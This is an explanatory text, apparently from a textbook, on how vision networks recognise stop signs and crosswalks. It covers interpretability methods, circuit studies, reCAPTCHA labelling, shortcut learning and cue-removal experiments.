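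The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many pictures through the network and look at the ones that activate that unit most. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, points out that if the top pictures all show a dog with a tennis ball, the unit might be responding to the dog, the ball or both. Likewise, a unit whose top pictures all show stop signs could be responding to the colour, the outline, the letters or the pole. Looking at pictures that activate the unit only moderately can help, because they often lack some of these cues.

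*Feature visualisation* creates a picture instead of searching for one. The network's weights stay fixed while a program changes the pixels. It usually starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation. After many repetitions, it approaches

x* = argmax h(x)

which means the picture x for which the activation h(x) is greatest. For a whole channel, h is the sum of the activations at all positions. The results tend to be noisy, so programs often shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly between steps, or penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels.

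Olah and colleagues argue that this method reveals causes, since everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation. Letters in the visualisation of a stop sign unit, for example, would be evidence that letters activate the unit. The argument is weaker when the program also uses a second network, trained on photographs, to make the pictures look natural, because some of the detail may come from that network.

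A program can also look for the picture that lowers a unit's value the most. For one unit in InceptionV1, measured before the ReLU, the highest values come from wheels and the lowest from something that seems to have eyes. A researcher who looked only at the picture with the highest value would call the unit a wheel detector and miss what lowers its value.

Neither method measures how well a unit matches a concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced *Network Dissection* in 2017 to do this. As *Learned Features* explains, it has three steps:

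1. Collect pictures in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. Bau's team assembled a collection called Broden, with 60,000 pictures and over 1,000 concepts, including 11 colours, 47 textures, 234 parts and 585 objects.
2. Run the pictures through the network and find the level that only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations exceed. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above that level.
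3. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that people assigned to each concept.

The comparison uses a score called *intersection over union*:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Mₖ(x) is the set of pixels in picture x that channel k marks, and L_c(x) is the set that people labelled with concept c. The top of the fraction is the number of pixels in both sets, and the bottom is the number in at least one, each totalled over all the pictures. A perfect match scores 1. Bau's team counted a channel as a detector of a concept if it scored above 0.04.

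That threshold is low. Suppose stop signs cover 10,000 pixels in a collection and a channel marks 8,000. If 3,000 pixels are in both sets, the score is 3,000 / 15,000 = 0.2, about the same as for the chapter's example of a dog detector. But 700 shared pixels would be enough to pass, since 700 / 17,300 is just over 0.04. More than 90% of the pixels the channel marks would then be outside the stop signs.

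Still, the results support the general picture. In several kinds of network, Bau's team found detectors for colours and textures mostly in the lower layers and detectors for parts and objects mostly in the higher ones.

### Curves and cars

Olah and colleagues went further than matching units to concepts. They also studied the weights between units, and proposed three claims that they openly call speculative:

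- **Features.** Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into *circuits*, parts of the network that compute something identifiable. Researchers can understand these too.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks.

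Their most thorough case is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, each responding to curves at a different angle. They give seven arguments that these units detect curves, four of which concern the units' behaviour. Feature visualisation produces curves, and the ImageNet pictures that activate a unit most contain curves at the expected angle. Computer-drawn curves near that angle also activate the unit, but straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly. When the researchers rotated a picture, the unit's activation gradually fell while the activation of the unit for the next angle rose.

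The other three arguments come from the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The weights from a simpler detector with the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid in which the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit becomes active when the earlier ones find short pieces of curve all along the arc. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. Units that use the curve detectors' output respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes, as one would expect. Finally, the researchers set every weight by hand according to this explanation, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

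This is unusually strong evidence for what a unit does. But a curve detector may still occasionally respond to something else, and Olah and colleagues could not explain the role of many small weights.

The car detector is several layers deeper. Windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part raise its activation. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, draw attention to the negative weights in this circuit: wheels at the top and windows at the bottom lower the activation. So the unit responds to an arrangement of parts, not just to their presence. (In the next layer, the car feature is spread over units that mostly respond to dogs.)

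InceptionV1 has a circuit that detects dog heads facing either way. Over several layers, separate units respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, each with negative weights to the other. Later units take input from both and respond to either. A network trained on signs from many countries could handle variation in stop signs the same way, with later units that respond to either the red octagon or Japan's red triangle.

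Olah and colleagues had only what they call anecdotal evidence for universality. They found curve detectors in several other types of network, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

### How a network could assemble an octagon

An octagon detector could work like the car detector, with edges in place of wheels and windows. The network in the following example is invented.

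Suppose an earlier layer has detectors for horizontal, vertical and diagonal edges. A later unit takes eight inputs from them, one for each side of the sign: a horizontal edge at the top, a diagonal one at the upper right, a vertical one on the right, and so on. Each input is 1 if that edge is present and 0 if it isn't. The unit multiplies each input by a weight of 1, sums the results, adds a bias of −6 and applies a ReLU.

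| Shape | Sum of the inputs | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Octagon | 8 | 2 |
| Octagon with one side behind leaves | 7 | 1 |
| Octagon with two sides behind leaves | 6 | 0 |
| Square of the same width | 4 | 0 |
| Circle, if each edge detector responds to it with 0.7 | 5.6 | 0 |

Because of the bias, the unit activates only when nearly the whole outline is present. A circle is difficult to exclude because its edge runs in each of the eight directions at some point. If the edge detectors were less selective and each responded to the circle with 0.8, the sum would be 6.4 and a round no-entry sign would slightly activate the unit. Negative weights from curve detectors would prevent this, much as the car detector's negative weights count against misplaced wheels. The unit also works only for upright signs of about one size, so a network would need several such units or some other way to handle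 different distances.

The rotation test from the curve study would help distinguish units that respond to a stop sign's outline from units that respond to its lettering. Turning the sign by 45 degrees leaves the octagonal outline unchanged but tilts the word STOP. A unit that responds to the outline should therefore respond as strongly at 45 degrees as it does to an upright sign, and more weakly at 22.5 degrees. If a unit responds to the lettering, its response would not recover at 45 degrees.

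### Automatic searches for circuits

Olah and colleagues traced their circuits by hand, which took thousands of hours. Newer methods automatically remove parts of a network and check whether the remainder still produces the same outputs. If it does, researchers call the remainder a *faithful* circuit.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) removed filters from small convolutional networks, including one trained on the German road sign benchmark. Their program sets the filters' outputs to zero one at a time, and removes a filter permanently if the class scores for a batch of pictures stay close to those of the full network. Across 100 batches, an average of about 29 filters remained.

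Hadad and colleagues then asked whether the circuit would still match the full network if the pictures changed very slightly. A verifier, a program that proves statements about every input within a given range, can check this without testing the pictures one at a time. The ordinary circuits for road signs passed in only 27.6% of cases. When the researchers used the verifier to check every removal, all the circuits passed, and they had about 30 filters on average. But each search took about 16 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest networks. The test also shows only that these filters are sufficient, not what each one responds to.

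The same paper uses a toy network to show why there may be no single circuit to find. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and its output always equals x₂. One unit copies x₂, another copies x₁, and a third outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they match. Comparing the outputs of the second and third units in the same way also gives x₂. The first unit alone and the other two together are both faithful circuits, though they share no units.

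### Circuits in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional filters to trace. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between patches of the picture, and an *MLP block*, which processes each patch separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, from which all later components take their input. One can therefore treat the network as a diagram with a line, or *edge*, from each component to every later one that receives its output. (These edges have nothing to do with edges in a picture.)

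In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits made of such edges in two transformers: ViT-B, trained on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP, trained to match pictures with text. For each class, they took 128 pictures that the network classified correctly and paired each with a copy in which the object was replaced with plausible background. They tested one edge at a time by replacing its signal with the signal from the copy without the object. If this barely changed the score for the class, they dropped the edge from the circuit.

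To test faithfulness, Żukowska and colleagues let only the remaining edges carry signals from the original picture and measured how often the network still gave the right class. On ViT-B, accuracy was nearly perfect with fewer than 10% of the edges. The strongest rival method, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, needed about ten times as many for comparable accuracy. They write that they extracted a circuit for each ImageNet class, but the settings they list cover only 20 classes.

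Related classes had similar circuits. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. But when the researchers repeated the search for one class with different pictures, the overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was only 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of equal size would then each contain 75% to 89% of the other's edges. The researchers attribute the differences between these repeated searches to redundancy in the network, which would be a large-scale version of the toy example.

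The researchers also tested whether interfering with a circuit changes the network's answers as expected. Large text placed on a picture made OpenCLIP give the class named by the text 39.1% of the time. They found circuits for this error and subtracted the direction associated with the text from the signals in them. The rate fell to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same to random circuits of equal size did not have this effect, so at least part of the circuit carries the influence of written words.

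The design is less informative about backgrounds. Both versions of a picture have almost the same background, so edges that carry background information make little difference in the test and are left out of the circuit. When the researchers measure accuracy, these edges still carry background information from the second version. If a network relied partly on the road and sky to recognise a stop sign, the measured accuracy of its "stop sign circuit" would therefore benefit from edges outside the circuit.

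### Circuits that stay the same when the pictures change

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that different sets of pictures lead to different circuits. They start with 50 pictures of a class and delete each with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20. An ordinary search method then picks out the channels that matter most for the class. They repeat this 1,000 times, with new random deletions each time, and keep only the channels that appear in at least 95% of the resulting circuits.

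A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the decision to keep a channel would not change under up to r edits to the set of pictures. An edit means adding, removing or replacing one picture. With deletion probability p and threshold τ,

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. Larger guarantees require more deletions and hence more pictures. With 1,000 pictures per class, the method still worked well with a guarantee of 59 edits.

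The main results are for ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The table gives the highest accuracy for any circuit size, with the share of channels in brackets. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them.

| Pictures | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

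It is suspicious that a third of a network does so much better than the whole. The likely reason is that Anani and colleagues scored each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. Removing channels that support other classes makes the circuit more likely to answer "crocodile", even if it is no better at recognising crocodiles. Testing it on pictures of other animals would show whether it has improved.

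Anani and colleagues believe that their method removes channels that respond to misleading cues, and they have some evidence. In the circuit for digital watches, the channels they kept respond to watch faces and dials, while many of those they dropped respond to hands and wrists. The benefit was much smaller on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where the certified circuits' best accuracy was within about two percentage points of the ordinary circuits' best.

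### Units without names and misleading pictures

Many units do not fit the progression from edges to objects. In one of the last convolutional layers of VGG, another network trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection found no matching concept for 193 of 512 channels, even though its threshold for a match is low. It labelled another 91 channels in that layer as dog detectors, probably because ImageNet has so many breeds of dog.

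Network Dissection can only find concepts on its list, so a channel without a match may still have an understandable role. For example, InceptionV1 has a family of units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other. These units puzzled Olah and colleagues at first, and no everyday word describes the pattern, but it often marks the boundary between an object and an out-of-focus background. The researchers could test these units with much the same methods as the curve detectors. Other units are harder to explain because they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

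A network can be accurate without having channels that match nameable concepts. Bau's team replaced the channels of one layer with mixtures of them that preserved the network's performance, but fewer of the new channels matched a concept. A method that examines channels one at a time can therefore miss information that is present in the layer as a whole.

Feature visualisation can give a false sense of understanding. Many of the pictures show nothing that people can name, and in some, viewers can tell only that yellow may be involved. There are also too many pictures to study. InceptionV1 has over 5,000 channels, and *Learned Features* calculates that showing each one's positive and negative visualisations along with eight photographs would take more than 50,000 pictures. Readers therefore usually see a selection, which is most likely to include the clearest examples.

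A correct description of what activates a unit leaves out the unit's effect on the network's answer. Liu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and found a unit in its first hidden layer that was strongly active for pictures of a 3 but added little to the score for "3". They calculated the contribution of each of the 16,384 paths from this unit to that score. Many had strong effects, but the positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out. Similarly, a unit could respond reliably to octagons and still have almost no effect on the score for "stop sign".

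## Crosswalks: recognising a pattern that has no fixed outline

The invented octagon detector worked because the eight edges of a stop sign always lie in the same positions relative to one another. A crosswalk has no such arrangement: the paint wears away, the number of bars varies, and the two-line style common in the United States has none. A stop line, which shows drivers where to halt, is about as thick as those two lines and often lies right beside them. (In most American states the law also recognises crosswalks at ordinary intersections where nobody has painted anything, and no network could find those by their markings.)

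### How distance changes the pattern

A stop sign faces the driver, so it keeps its proportions as it shrinks with distance. A crosswalk lies flat on the road and loses height much faster than width. In a simple camera with a focal length of f pixels, an object W metres wide at a distance of Z metres is fW/Z pixels wide. If a bar starts at distance Z and runs L metres further along the road, a camera h metres above the road records it with a height of

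fhL / (Z(Z + L))

Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera 1.5 metres up, and bars half a metre wide and three metres long.

| Distance | Stop sign, 0.75 m across | One bar of a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 75 pixels wide, 75 high | 50 pixels wide, 35 high |
| 50 m | 15 pixels wide, 15 high | 10 pixels wide, 1.7 high |

At 50 metres the crosswalk is a row of pale dashes less than two pixels high, while the sign is still a small octagon.

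Distance also affects which layers can detect the pattern. A unit's *receptive field* is the part of the picture that can influence its activation. In a network with 3 × 3 filters and a 2 × 2 pooling layer after each convolution, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide in the first convolutional layer and 8, 18, 38, 78, 158 and 318 pixels wide in the next six. Three bars with gaps of the same width take up 250 pixels at 10 metres, so only a unit in the seventh layer has a receptive field wide enough to cover all three. At 50 metres they take up 50 pixels, and the fifth layer is enough. A network that handles both distances therefore needs either detectors at several depths or some way of rescaling the picture.

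### Features that could carry a crosswalk

The most obvious way for a network to recognise a crosswalk would be to detect repeated light and dark bars. Earlier layers respond to the left and right edges of a painted bar, and a later unit could combine the responses to regularly spaced edges. Such a unit would also respond to a fence, a staircase or the shadow of a railing.

Programmers once chose the features for crosswalk detectors by hand. *Deep Learning Based Large-Scale Automatic Satellite Crosswalk Classification* (2017) describes an earlier system that gave a neural network eleven measurements of "stripelets", or pairs of lines. Its author reported that it could not handle shadows and found only white crosswalks. The 2017 project instead trained convolutional networks to learn features from almost 250,000 satellite pictures, which a program had gathered and labelled.

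A network can also use the surroundings, such as asphalt, kerbs and the layout of a junction. Suppose a unit multiplies the response of a bar detector by 4, adds 3 if there is asphalt around the pattern and a kerb at each end, and has a bias of −4. A fresh crosswalk with a bar response of 1 gives 4 + 3 − 4 = 3, and a worn one with a response of 0.4 gives 1.6 + 3 − 4 = 0.6. A garden fence with a bar response of 1 gives 4 − 4 = 0 because it lacks those surroundings. But stray lane markings at a junction with the same surroundings also give 0.6 if their bar response is 0.4, so the weights that help the unit detect worn crosswalks also cause false alarms in the places where crosswalks usually are.

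### Marking pixels instead of drawing boxes

Background can take up more of a bounding box than the crosswalk does. If a crosswalk runs diagonally between opposite corners of a picture, and extends a tenth of the picture's height above and below the diagonal, the smallest upright box around it is the whole picture. Background fills 81% of that box.

*CrosswalkNet* (2025), a system for aerial photographs, reduces this problem by rotating each box to match the crosswalk. Its sample results include crosswalks in the shadow of buildings, under trees and with faded paint. Car parks were also difficult because some of their no-parking hash lines, lane dividers and arrows look like crosswalks. The system distinguishes hash lines from crosswalks in the samples, but a few chosen pictures aren't enough to establish how often it succeeds. A rotated box fits less well in a picture taken from a car, where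 perspective makes the far side of a crosswalk look narrower than the near side.

Segmentation avoids the problem by giving every pixel its own score, so a car parked on the crosswalk leaves a hole in the marked area. *End-to-End Deep Structured Models for Drawing Crosswalks* (2020) combines camera pictures with laser measurements of the road. Its network produces one map of the pixels that belong to a crosswalk and another of how close each pixel is to the crosswalk's boundary. A further step turns the two maps into a polygon. Worn paint and poor pictures caused many of the failures.

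The same project provides a real case of the missing no-entry sign. Every picture in its original training set contained a crosswalk, so training never penalised the network for finding one where there was none. The network's false positive rate was 5.7%, and it fell to 0.04% after retraining with 45% added images, none of which contained a crosswalk.

Marking pixels by hand is slow, so some researchers use networks to do part of it. *Data-Efficient Crosswalk Segmentation from Overhead CCTV via Confidence- and Geometry-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) deals with fixed street cameras, whose high viewpoint, night lighting and small, partly hidden crosswalks differ from what a driver sees. The researchers trained a network on a small set of hand-marked pictures and ran it on 5,926 unmarked ones. They discarded predictions with low confidence or an implausible area, and used the best of the rest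 as labels for a second round of training.

A network that mistakes stop lines for crosswalks can pass the mistake on to a second network trained on its guesses. When the researchers audited their work, they found that a data-loading error had left every hand-marked picture out of the second round, so the second network learned only from the first one's guesses. They also had no independent hand-marked test of the second network. They therefore claim good evidence only for the first network and the system's speed, and leave open whether the extra pictures helped.

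### Stripes or surroundings?

None of these results shows how much a network relies on the stripes and how much on the surrounding road. Something other than a crosswalk must have triggered the 2020 project's false positives, but it could have been other paint as easily as the layout of a junction.

*OmniAcc* (2025), which describes an assistant for people who need accessible routes, comes closest to testing whether the surroundings matter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text, had to say whether pictures showed a crosswalk and why. In one set of pictures, everything outside the relevant regions was blurred. The blurring was meant to help, but in some cases the model had trouble telling crosswalk markings from other road features. This is only weak evidence that the surroundings matter, because blurring doesn't remove them completely and the choice of what to leave sharp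 gives the model a hint about where to look.

The model's explanations are no better as evidence. GPT-4o wrongly reported a crosswalk in one unblurred picture, and its stated reason was that two parallel white lines crossed the intersection and lined up with the sidewalks. This reason involves both the paint and its surroundings, so it doesn't separate the two, and a written reason may not match the computation that produced the answer.

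There appears to be no crosswalk study that fully separates the two. One could do it with four kinds of picture: a crosswalk at a junction, the same junction with the stripes erased, the stripes pasted onto a lawn, and the lawn alone. Comparing the scores would show what the stripes and the junction each contribute, and whether the stripes count for more on a road. (Because a row of bars is as much a texture as a shape, the result would also bear on the dispute over which of the two networks favour.)

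### Crosswalk tiles and where their labels come from

Many people have had to decide where a crosswalk ends because of reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling a website's human visitors apart from programs. It has two main kinds of picture challenge. In one, the user selects all the images with crosswalks from nine separate pictures. In the other, the user selects all the squares with crosswalks from a single photograph divided into a 4 × 4 grid. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, collected 1,000 challenges from various websites. Crosswalks were the target in 15.7% of them, behind only bicycles and buses.

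The original reCAPTCHA, which helped to digitise books, shows how agreement among users can produce a label. Each user saw two scanned words. The correct reading of one was already known, and the system used it to check the user. The other had been read differently by two text-reading programs or was not in the dictionary. Each program's reading counted for half a point and each user's answer for one point, and the system accepted a reading once it had 2.5 points. A reading therefore needed two users if one of the programs had suggested it, and three if neither had.

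Google added Street View photographs to the scanned words in 2012. A similar scheme would work for crosswalk tiles, where some tiles would have known answers and the system would collect votes on the rest, but how Google actually combines users' answers about pictures is much less clear.

Google has given different accounts of how it uses the answers. *Creation of Value*, an undated copy of Google's promotional text on someone else's website, lists "annotating images, and building machine learning datasets" among the uses of people's effort. Many people have assumed that this includes training self-driving cars. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) mentions this suspicion, citing the large number of traffic pictures. In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied that the data was used for self-driving cars and said that it was used only to improve Google Maps.

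Google has since changed reCAPTCHA's terms. Sheik (2026), a Google employee, announced in *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from data controller to data processor* that from 2 April 2026 Google would process reCAPTCHA data as its customers instruct. According to heise online's *No more data collection frenzy*, Google may now use the data it collects only to provide, maintain and secure reCAPTCHA. This appears to rule out training a car's crosswalk detector on new answers. But the change mainly concerns users' personal data, and it's unclear whether it covers a stored vote count for a tile with no link to any user. The change also doesn't establish what Google did with earlier answers.

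### A square with a sliver of paint

Suppose the diagonal crosswalk described above appears in a 4 × 4 grid. The four squares on the diagonal are each 64% crosswalk. Six squares next to them each have a triangle of crosswalk in one corner, covering 8% of the square, and the other six have none. The right answer is ten squares if any trace of crosswalk counts, but four if a square must be at least 10% crosswalk.

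The instruction to select squares "with crosswalks" doesn't specify which rule to use, and examining the picture more closely won't resolve the ambiguity. It's also unclear whether to select a square that contains only the dark gap between two bars, or a car's wheel standing on the crosswalk. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used different rules for different programs. One selected a square if the detected object's box covered at least 10% of the square, while another was instructed to select any square with a visible trace of the object.

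Voting produces an answer in such cases but doesn't make the category more precise. If six out of ten people select a tile containing a sliver of crosswalk and the system goes by the majority, the label is "crosswalk". If the system requires 80% agreement, the tile has no label. How the votes are used also affects what a network learns. With the logarithmic loss from the section on training, a network that trains on all ten answers as separate labels has the lowest average loss when it gives the tile a probability of 0.6. If it trains only on the majority label, its loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training pushes it towards certainty even though four of the ten people didn't select the tile.

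### How well programs recognise the tiles

Programs are good at naming the main object in an individual picture. Plesner and colleagues trained a convolutional network on about 14,000 labelled pictures in 13 classes, and its first choice was right 82.4% of the time. It recognised all the fire hydrants, 97% of the buses, 89% of the bicycles and 84% of the bridges.

The 4 × 4 grids are harder. Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested two general-purpose models on 338 of them, counting an answer as correct only if it included exactly the right squares. OWLv2 draws a box around an object named in a text, and they selected the squares it covered. CLIP compares each square separately with a short text. The table shows every object with at least 20 grids.

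| Object | Grids | OWLv2 (boxes) | CLIP (single squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 33 | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| Traffic lights | 49 | 65.3% | 12.2% |
| Stairs | 21 | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Motorcycles | 132 | 35.6% | 5.3% |
| Bicycles | 68 | 35.3% | 20.6% |
| Crosswalks | 24 | 0.0% | 12.5% |

CLIP solved only three of the crosswalk grids (12.5%), so its lead over OWLv2 there could be chance. OWLv2 solved none of them, which is much less likely to be chance given that it solved 43.5% of all the grids. It never detected a crosswalk with confidence, whatever threshold was set, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute this to crosswalks being flat. The result for stairs fits their explanation, since stairs are also rows of parallel bars but have depth. Another possible explanation is that people who draw boxes for training data seldom treat a crosswalk as an object. COCO, for example, has no crosswalk class.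 The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Even if OWLv2 had detected crosswalks confidently, its boxes would often have selected too many squares, as the diagonal example shows.

A newer and much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, solved 191 of 200 challenges with separate pictures. Seven of its nine errors were about buses or cars, so at most two involved crosswalks, although crosswalks make up about a fifth of the challenges of this kind in the collection. On the 4 × 4 grids it solved only 101 of 200. It usually identified the right object, and most of its errors involved one to three squares at the object's edge. The answer key for each grid came from one person, so some of these errors may only reflect a difference over where the object's border lies.

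## Which cues decide: colour, outline, lettering or background

A network that correctly labels a German stop sign could be responding to the red paint, the eight sides, the word STOP, the junction behind the sign, or some mixture of these. Measuring its accuracy on ordinary German photographs, however many, can't show which, because these cues nearly always occur together. Foreign signs such as Japan's red triangle separate the cues, but the streets around them also look different, so a network could fail on them for several reasons.

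To find out which cue matters, researchers have to separate cues that usually appear together. They can add a cue that doesn't belong, remove one that does, make two cues conflict, or change the background. They have tried all four methods, though not always on road signs.

### Why an easy cue crowds out others

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define the object. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) credits the idea to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, and notes that a network relying on a shortcut can fail when the correlation between cue and label changes. The gold and black stars in the truck and plane pictures were shortcuts. A junction is also a shortcut if a network uses it to recognise stop signs, because a stop sign in a field is still a stop sign.

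The cues on the sign itself are harder to classify. Red paint and eight sides are conventions, and a road authority could have chosen others. A network that relied only on an octagonal outline would do very well in Germany but miss every stop sign in Japan, where the signs are inverted triangles.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain a network's choice of cue by two properties. *Predictivity* is how reliably a cue indicates the label. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the cue from its input. To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data in which each example has two hidden values, a "core" value and a "shortcut" value. The label y is +1 or −1, and the predictivity of a value z is the probability that its sign matches the label:

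ρ = P(y = sign(z))

They then multiplied each of the two values by a factor α and spread the results over 100 input numbers. A larger factor makes a value more available but no more informative.

Some reliance on a shortcut is reasonable if it carries information, so Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When both values had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied too much on the one with the larger factor. If the factor was large enough, they preferred the more available value even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased. Models without ReLUs or similar steps showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to produce it. (In the earlier example with two pictures, a single unit did favour the stronger detector, but there the two cues never disagreed, so the data could not correct the imbalance.)

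For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, and with several approximations, Hermann and colleagues derived which way the bias goes. It depends on the sign of

(α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂²)(α₁ − α₂)

where μ is a number that increases with predictivity. A positive result means a bias towards the more available cue. Suppose cue 1 has α = 2 and μ = 1, which corresponds to a predictivity of 84%, and cue 2 has α = 1 and μ = 1.5, or 93%. The result is (4 − 2.25)(2 − 1) = 1.75, so the network leans towards cue 1 although cue 2 is the better guide. If cue 2 has μ = 3, or 99.9%, the result is (4 − 9)(2 − 1) = −5, and the bias is towards cue 2. When the cues are equally predictive, the two brackets always have the same sign, so the more available cue always has the advantage.

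The area a cue covers in a picture partly determines how available it is. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours carried the two values. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, even when it was less predictive. The researchers also used photographs of birds in front of land or water. When the background pointed to the wrong kind of bird, networks did better if the background was smaller or had no colour. By area alone, the red paint on a stop sign should be more available than the white letters or the sign's thin outline.

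A cue that a network learns early can stop it from learning others, an effect called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for frequent features that leave too little gradient for rare ones. This happens because training changes each weight in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability. Suppose a network develops a red detector first, and this alone raises the predicted probability for its stop sign pictures to 0.99. The remaining error is 0.01, compared with 0.5 at the start, so each change to the weight on "octagonal" is fifty times smaller than it would have been, even though the octagon is as predictive as before.

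*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden ReLU units. In one version of the data, a straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned to use only the horizontal position. In the other, the points were shifted slightly so that no straight line could separate the classes, and the network used both coordinates. Longer training, weight decay and other standard adjustments did not make the network use both coordinates in the first version. A few awkward examples can therefore matter more than many ordinary ones. If the training data for stop signs includes a red no-entry sign, for example, the network can't eliminate its error by detecting red alone.

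Predictivity and availability are partly linked in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which measures availability differently, found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased.

### Artificial signs and a coloured patch

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) varied the cues of road signs separately. Each of their 7,227 artificial signs combines a shape (such as an octagon, circle, diamond or triangle), a colour scheme and a symbol (such as the word STOP or a speed limit) on a random background. One is a blue diamond that reads STOP, and another is a yellow triangle with a limit of 100 km/h. The researchers explain that realistic pictures could not separate the octagon from the word.

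They used the artificial signs to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether "red", "octagonal" or "STOP" can be read from a network's activations. They could then state rules connecting these concepts to the network's answer. Their main example is "red and octagonal implies stop sign". A network breaks this rule if the probes find both concepts but it gives a different answer.

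The rule holds on German roads, but it would fail for a red octagon with a speed limit on it. The experiments used a stricter rule, under which something is a stop sign if and only if it is octagonal, red and marked STOP. The artificial signs were used to train the probes, not to test the network's answers, so this part of the study doesn't show which of the three cues those answers depend on.

Dankworth and colleagues also tested directly whether networks take an easy shortcut. They added a coloured patch of 5 × 5 pixels to the left side of every 64 × 64 pixel picture in the German benchmark, covering 0.6% of its area. Each class had a different patch colour, so a network could classify every training picture correctly from the patch colour alone. The researchers trained five networks on these pictures and measured their performance on the original data.

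The table gives the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of a network's "stop" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of real stop signs it finds). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns show the results after further training on a mixture of unaltered pictures and pictures with small deliberate changes. The changes were designed to produce wrong answers in one version and to make the network break the rules in the other.

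| Network | Trained without patches | Trained with patches | Retrained, wrong answers | Retrained, broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | .968 | .522 | .965 | .965 |
| M3 | .985 | .989 | .989 | .989 |
| ResNet-8 | .831 | .296 | .861 | .881 |
| Vision transformer | .917 | .132 | .926 | .939 |
| VGG-16 | .880 | .689 | .988 | .993 |

Four of the five networks did much worse after training with the patches, and the vision transformer lost most of its ability to recognise signs. A solid colour in a fixed place is probably easy to extract, however small it is. The area a cue covers can't explain the drop in performance, since the sign is far larger than the patch.

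M3, a simple convolutional network, was unaffected. It had the same pictures and labels as the others, so a network doesn't always rely on a cue that is perfectly predictive and seems easy to learn. Dankworth and colleagues don't explain M3's result. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, argue that convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks differ in how readily they take shortcuts because they process spatial information differently. That can't fully explain M3's result, because LeNet-5 is also convolutional and its score fell by almost half.

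The recovery after retraining is harder to interpret. Dankworth and colleagues don't specify whether the retraining pictures still had the patches. If the patches were gone, the networks could no longer use the shortcut, and some recovery would be expected whatever changes the researchers made. It is also unclear how much the rules contributed. As a check, the researchers retrained the networks on pictures altered to follow the rules *more* closely, and the scores were within about 0.02 of those in the last column.

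### Signs with a feature missing

Removing a cue tests more directly whether a network needs it. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often 100 people and sign detection software recognised a stop sign in pictures that each lacked one of its features.

| Missing feature | People | Detector |
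|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

Missing text caused the most trouble for people and the least for the detector. When only one feature was removed, the detector's recognition rate was lowest without the shape. So people seemed to depend most on the text, and the detector on the shape.

Ma and colleagues' experiment is too small to establish whether the detector relies more on shape or text. It used three pictures for each condition, so one unusual picture could change a result by up to 33 percentage points, which is more than the 20-point difference between the results without shape and without text. The experiment also has no result for a complete sign, so readers can't calculate how much removing each feature reduced recognition.

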